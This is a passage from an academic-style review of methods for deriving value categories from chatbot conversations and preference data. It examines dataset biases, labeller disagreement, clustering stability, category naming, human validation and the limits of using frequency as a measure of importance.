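| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | a scoring function that people share | none | set by the researchers | none | prediction of newcomers' choices |

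In every row, the investigators set the number of categories, either directly or through a rule they chose. Language models do some of the labelling or naming in six of the seven rows. No team reports asking people to name the values in a text before showing them a model's answer, although Movva and colleagues came close by comparing their features with annotators' own explanations.

Few of the teams changed one choice at a time to measure its effect on the result. Better measurements come from other research, most of it on topics rather than values.

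### The sample

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) applied one taxonomy of uses and topics to English conversations from three public collections. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. LMSYS's users tried out and compared models on a public website. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. A language model labelled the conversations, and each could belong to several categories.

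| Category | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| information retrieval | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

Differences like these would also affect a count of values. If a chatbot expressed "personal agency" in 40% of conversations that involve advice and 5% of the others, its overall rate would be about 15% in WildChat and 25% in ShareGPT, even though it behaved the same way in both.

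One correction is to compare only conversations of the same kind, and Suh and Chang tested how well this works. They trained a classifier to tell which of two collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 79–86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then selected conversations so that both collections had the same mix of uses, topics, follow-up requests and lengths. The classifier was still right 75–83% of the time, so matching removed less than a fifth of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

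Anthropic's 2026 controls for task, topic and users' values are of the same general kind, so they probably don't account for many differences between users. Some of what the classifier picks up may be unrelated to values, such as a habit of writing very short messages.

Anthropic's 2022 preference data is the most distinctive. When the classifier chose among seven collections, it correctly identified 86% of the conversations from that dataset, compared with 26% for the least distinctive one. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold those conversations and told some of them to provoke harmful replies. Kostolansky, Siththaranjan and colleagues, and Movva and colleagues all used this data, so their findings from it may be less likely to hold for ordinary users.

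### The definition of a value

Methods that start from preference pairs usually accept anything that predicts a choice, whether or not it concerns values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* used a language model to classify the comments people wrote to explain their preferences in PRISM conversations that were meant to be about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency.

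The researchers split the pairs into four groups by how far apart the two responses' values were. The share of comments that mentioned values was 5.7% in the closest group, then 15.5%, 13.9%, and 10.4% in the furthest, so it did not rise steadily with distance. Like the explanations that Bell and colleagues studied, comments probably understate the role of values. Still, a researcher who wants to derive values from preference pairs would need a definition of values that excludes fluency and accuracy, and would then have to discard most of what predicts the choices.

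People can also hold the same position because of different values. Two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, and the second cared about public safety and social order. A method that uses only their answers would record them as agreeing.

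### The labelling

A fixed list with written definitions may not solve the labelling problem. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's 19 refined values to label 5,211 posts from X. They trained their American participants on the values and turned away those who failed a short test. In the final data, 1,079 people each rated 30 posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each value. A typical post had six raters.

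For each post, the researchers compared the order in which two people ranked the 19 values. The average rank correlation was 0.20 between two people and 0.17 between people and GPT-4o. Raters of the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for all people and that it didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

Epstein and colleagues call rank correlation an extremely conservative measure of agreement. If two people each see only one faint value in a post, and it is a different value for each, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. But a simpler measure also shows disagreement. On average, a person's rating differed from the typical rating of the others by 1.1 points, and by 1.6 points for humility.

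Some of this disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. So low agreement isn't unique to free labels, and using psychologists' categories doesn't remove the labeller's influence. Reviewers approved nearly all of Claude's labels in 2025, and this result makes it less likely that they did so because the values were obvious.

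After Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the posts that people agreed about most, its correlation with individual raters rose to 0.29. This is higher than the correlation between two people, because a model that predicts the typical rating avoids each person's quirks. The model also leaves out the view of the minority who see humility in the post about disabilities.

With an untrained model, the task affects the risk of a wrong conclusion more than the prompt does. Baumann and colleagues found that this risk ranged from 5% when models labelled humour to over 65% when some models labelled ideology or framing, which are probably more like values than humour is. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the variation in risk that they could explain, and differences between prompts for less than 1%. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but a different wording could reverse the conclusion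 for any single hypothesis.

*Introducing HALC* (2025) compared hundreds of prompts for sorting comments into categories. Most were about 75% accurate, and a few did much worse. The more accurate prompts also produced more consistent answers when the researchers reran them.

### The number of categories and their boundaries

Researchers often compare two groupings of the same items with the adjusted Rand index:

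ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of items that both groupings keep together, and E is the value of S expected by chance. M is the number of pairs that each grouping keeps together, averaged over the two. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, one run might group "job security" and "stable income" as security and "learning" and "ambition" as growth, while a second run splits growth in two. Only the security pair is together in both runs, so S is 1, E is 1/3, M is 1.5 and the index is 0.57. If a third run splits security and keeps growth together, it shares no pair with the second run, and their index is −0.2. A score of 0.57 can therefore mean that one category split, which is less serious than labels being reshuffled between categories.

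*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) tested how well language models recover categories that people had already assigned. In its system, several agents propose categories from samples of the texts, and others merge the proposals, try them on new texts and revise them. The researchers ran the system with and without a target range for the number of categories (within 20% of the known number). They also ran two earlier methods: TopicGPT, which adds to a list of topics as it reads, and a method that names categories in batches of 15 texts and then merges the names.

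| Texts | Known categories | Agents with a target | Agents without | TopicGPT | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a bank | 77 | 83 | 72 | 5 | 131 |
| Voice commands, by purpose | 60 | 64 | 57 | 15 | 172 |
| The same commands, by subject | 18 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 476 |
| Titles of forum questions | 121 | 117 | 35 | 30 | 2,764 |

The two earlier methods are normally given some of the known categories as examples. Löwe and Silcock withheld these, which probably made the methods' counts worse, but the range of counts is still very wide. People had also sorted the same 2,974 voice commands in two sensible ways, into 60 purposes and into 18 subjects, so no single count is correct.

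When the agents grouped the voice commands by subject, they made two decisions that are easy to defend. They split the known category "play" into music, radio and podcasts, and games, and they put most volume commands with commands for lights and other devices.

In the forum titles, the system wrongly merged questions about three blockchain platforms. Two of the platforms had only 19 and 15 titles out of 4,156, and fewer than half of those titles named the platform. Few texts therefore clearly belonged to either category, which the system treated as a sign that the categories weren't real. Categories for rare values could be lost in the same way.

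The dataset closest to values is probably a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. Over three runs, the index of agreement between the agents' categories and those labels averaged 0.09, or 0.24 without the neutral comments. The averages for the other six datasets were between 0.45 and 0.71. The low agreement may be partly due to the human labels, since people also disagree about emotions.

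Random starting points also affect the result. *One note in three* (2026) clusters findings about AI systems that write doctors' notes. Three starting points gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average index of 0.73, and 24 combinations of settings gave between 17 and 54. The researchers had decided before reading any cluster that a good result would have 6 to 16. No combination met that standard, so they used the nearest one and disclosed this. They report that the finer settings only split up the same material without rearranging it.

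The choice of text can have a much larger effect. In *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a method for grouping research papers produced topics from titles and abstracts that hardly matched those it produced from keywords, with an index of 0.12. For values, a similar choice is whether to embed a short label, a definition or the whole reply.

Standard measures don't always determine the number of clusters either. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) tried 3 to 30 clusters of comments. The clusters became steadily tighter as their number increased, with no obvious place to stop, while a measure of their separation peaked at 21. The researchers chose 21 as a practical compromise, then combined these clusters into six broader profiles and a leftover group.

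Broad themes can be stable even when the boundaries between categories shift. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a language model described features that distinguish the reasoning of two other models, and the researchers repeated the process five times. The features formed 17 themes. Eleven appeared in at least four of the five runs, and only one was limited to a single run.

People and models may also produce categories of different sizes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the language model produced fewer and much larger themes from interviews than the human analyst did. If the same holds for values, a model that merges value labels would tend to hide distinctions a person would keep.

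### The names

When a model uses category names to sort texts, a name can change what its category contains. One of the bank's customers wrote that they "didn't receive the right amount of cash back", meaning cash from a machine, but Löwe and Silcock's system created a category for faulty loyalty rewards. Other complaints about cash machines fitted this category poorly, so an agent searched the texts. It found at least 15 complaints about cash machines and none about rewards, and the system rewrote the category's name and description.

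A wrong name for a value would be harder to catch. If a category of replies about saving face were named "respect", nearly all of them would seem to fit.

The top-level names in a hierarchy need the most caution because readers remember them best. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) sorts web searches into 88 categories under nine themes. After trying other ways to group the categories, the researchers concluded that the real structure was in the categories themselves. They describe the nine themes as a convenience and warn that any higher-level grouping may suggest a tidier taxonomy than the data supports. The five top-level Claude categories deserve a similar warning.

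### The validation

Automatic scores for the quality of categories can mislead. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) studied topic models, which describe each topic by a list of typical words. The usual score, coherence, is higher when the listed words often appear near each other. The paper compared three models by coherence and by two human tests. In one test, people rated how well the words went together, and in the other they tried to spot a word that didn't belong.

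One of the newer models clearly did best on the automatic score. People spotted the odd word more easily in that model's topics, but they rated the oldest model's topics higher. About a fifth of the time, even the best automatic scores showed a difference that people didn't see. People gave a poor rating to one high-scoring list, which consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on newer topic models and found that none had used a systematic human evaluation.

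The human tests had problems too. Only 23% of people found the odd word in a list that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", though the list makes sense to anyone who knows it came from property advertisements.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes a test closer to how researchers use categories. People read several texts from one group, work out what the category is, and then apply it to other texts. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on this test, so they can stand in for people.

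None of the teams in the table ran this test. It would suit value categories well because the readers never see the official name. If people read ten replies from the "personal agency" group and settled on "politeness", the official name would be doubtful. The finding about language models may not apply to value categories, though, because people agree less about values than about topics.

### Discovery or hidden judgement?

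The best argument for working from data is that it has turned up categories that nobody had listed and that a survey designer would have had little reason to ask about. For example, the Claude taxonomy separates "patient autonomy" from "learner autonomy". Movva and colleagues found that Arena's users prefer unsafe replies and that other annotators reject advice because it brings up sustainability.

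Data-driven work can also leave a record that others can check. Nobody can repeat Rokeach's reduction of a vast list to 36 values with one decision changed, but Liu and colleagues could regroup the published Claude list and compare the result with the original grouping.

Critics can reply that deriving categories from data still depends on the designers' judgement, but in settings and prompts that few readers will study. Examples are the minimum frequency of a label and an instruction to look for bad traits. Anyone who reads Schwartz's list knows that a psychologist wrote it and can argue with the theory behind it. A reader who learns that five categories came from 300,000 conversations may take the number five for a fact about Claude and not see that the designers' choices shaped it.

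Other researchers often can't fully repeat this work, even when the team documented it carefully. Anthropic keeps the conversations private for good reasons, and Huang and colleagues don't print the prompts that built their hierarchy. Löwe and Silcock point out that a commercial model's behaviour can change without notice when its developer updates it.

The evidence above supports the critics' view of broad categories. The number of these categories depends on a setting, their boundaries change between runs, and their names make them seem more orderly than they are. The defenders have a stronger case for narrow categories, particularly those that recur when someone repeats the analysis.

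### An older argument in sociology

Social scientists have argued about this since the 1960s. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss urged researchers to build their categories from interviews and observations instead of testing ready-made theories. In their method, a researcher labels each passage, compares it with earlier ones, and revises the categories until new material stops changing them. Glaser and Strauss advised against reading the existing literature first, in case it contaminated the categories.

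Glaser and Strauss later disagreed about how to do this. In 1990 Strauss and Juliet Corbin published a guide that told researchers to look for the conditions, actions and consequences of whatever they were studying. Glaser replied in 1992 that this scheme forces data into preconceived categories instead of letting categories emerge from the data. Kathy Charmaz, who had studied with both men, argued that categories don't simply emerge. She thought researchers construct them through their interactions with the people they study, and should therefore be open about their own part.

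Glaser would probably have made the same objection to Huang and colleagues' prompt, which lists four things to look for in Claude's replies. But the sociologists never found a way to label without assumptions, and there is no reason to expect a language model to do so. They did develop the useful habits of writing memos about why they created or merged a category and looking for cases that don't fit.

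The dispute remains unsettled in work with language models. *Position* (2025) surveys 56 studies that used language models to find themes in text. In 36 of them, the themes came from the text, an approach that can produce new insights. A codebook fixed in advance gives clearer definitions and makes studies easier to compare. The survey found no generally accepted standard for judging the results of either approach.

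### What the remedies can fix

Using several labelling models is the easiest remedy. For the climate study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each sorted the 21 clusters into the broader profiles and agreed on 19, so the profiles are unlikely to be the product of one model's quirks. But models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. They also agree less on harder tasks, as the tests of extracted principles showed.

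Human labels protect better against false findings. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a small set of human labels misses more real effects, and labels for values also depend on who does the labelling.

Epstein and colleagues deal with that difficulty by predicting each person's labels separately. Everyone answers the same 25 questions about posts that people tend to disagree on, and a model uses the answers to adjust its predictions for each person. With this adjustment, the average correlation between the predictions and individual raters' labels rose from 0.29 to 0.33. People still can't reject any of Schwartz's 19 values or add their own.

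Repeating the analysis shows which categories depend on chance. In *Multiplex coupling*, the index of agreement between single runs from different starting points was 0.43–0.76. When the researchers repeatedly combined many runs into one grouping, the index between those groupings was 0.76–0.94. How much of the work language models do may also affect stability. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a method that relies on clustering embeddings and makes fewer language model calls gave more stable taxonomies over five runs.

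Categories can be stable and still be wrong, for example if a labelling model labels politeness as warmth in every run. Publishing the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried stop researchers from picking the most convenient result, but they don't correct this kind of error.

Designers can also let people guide the process. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) reports that a method in which people supervised topic creation matched known categories best overall, ahead of methods that relied on language models alone. The result favours human judgement partly because people also created the known categories.

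The dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* has the most elaborate mixture of theory, language models and human participants. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part. Language models first filtered a pool of questions, and one filter kept only those that touched on dimensions from four established theories of values or culture. Participants then chose questions that they found realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. For each question, they picked values from a prepared list, added any that were missing, ranked them and wrote a response. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

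Participants' rankings contained information that a standard questionnaire missed. A participant's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a particular situation only 53% of the time. People gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction in questions about law and justice, but favored self-direction in questions about their own lives.

So asking people directly helped, but they had no influence over the filter. It would probably have removed a question about a value outside all four theories before any participant saw it.

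*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) describes a method called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot first interviews each participant about a dilemma and helps them put into words what they would pay attention to when choosing well. Participants then compare values from different people and judge which is wiser in that situation, and these judgements become the links in a graph. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well.

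This gives the people described a chance to object to a category, which none of the studies of Claude conversations offered. But a language model still words the values, and feeling well represented is weak evidence of accuracy, as it was for the film viewers in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study.

### Why frequency doesn't show importance

Rokeach and Schwartz asked people how important each value was to them. A count of values in conversations instead measures how often a situation calls for a value and how readily the labelling model detects it. Suppose "clarity" appears in 300 conversations out of 1,000 and "child safety" in two. If child safety overrode every other consideration in those two conversations, and clarity gave way whenever it conflicted with anything, child safety would be the more important value despite its lower count.

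Measuring importance therefore requires cases in which values conflict. Chen and colleagues measure it by how often each value wins in dilemmas. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* uses participants' rankings of their values, and the researchers checked that the order mattered. A language model judged 95.3% of participants' written responses consistent with their ranked values, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking.

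Even a value that people consider important may be wrong. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many countries, and a count of opinions at the time would have ranked their view near the bottom. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. Movva and colleagues needed a standard from outside the data when they overruled Arena's votes against refusals.

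The share of people who accept a principle can still be a reason to adopt it, if the public should have a say in how widely used AI models behave. But this requires counting people who have considered the principle, and counting conversations is a poor substitute because one heavy user can contribute hundreds. The argument also depends on a belief in democratic decision-making, which conversations and preference pairs can't justify. Moral graph elicitation asks participants which value is wiser, which is closer to the right question than which value is more common. But their answers only show what they believe, and a majority can be wrong about which value is wiser.
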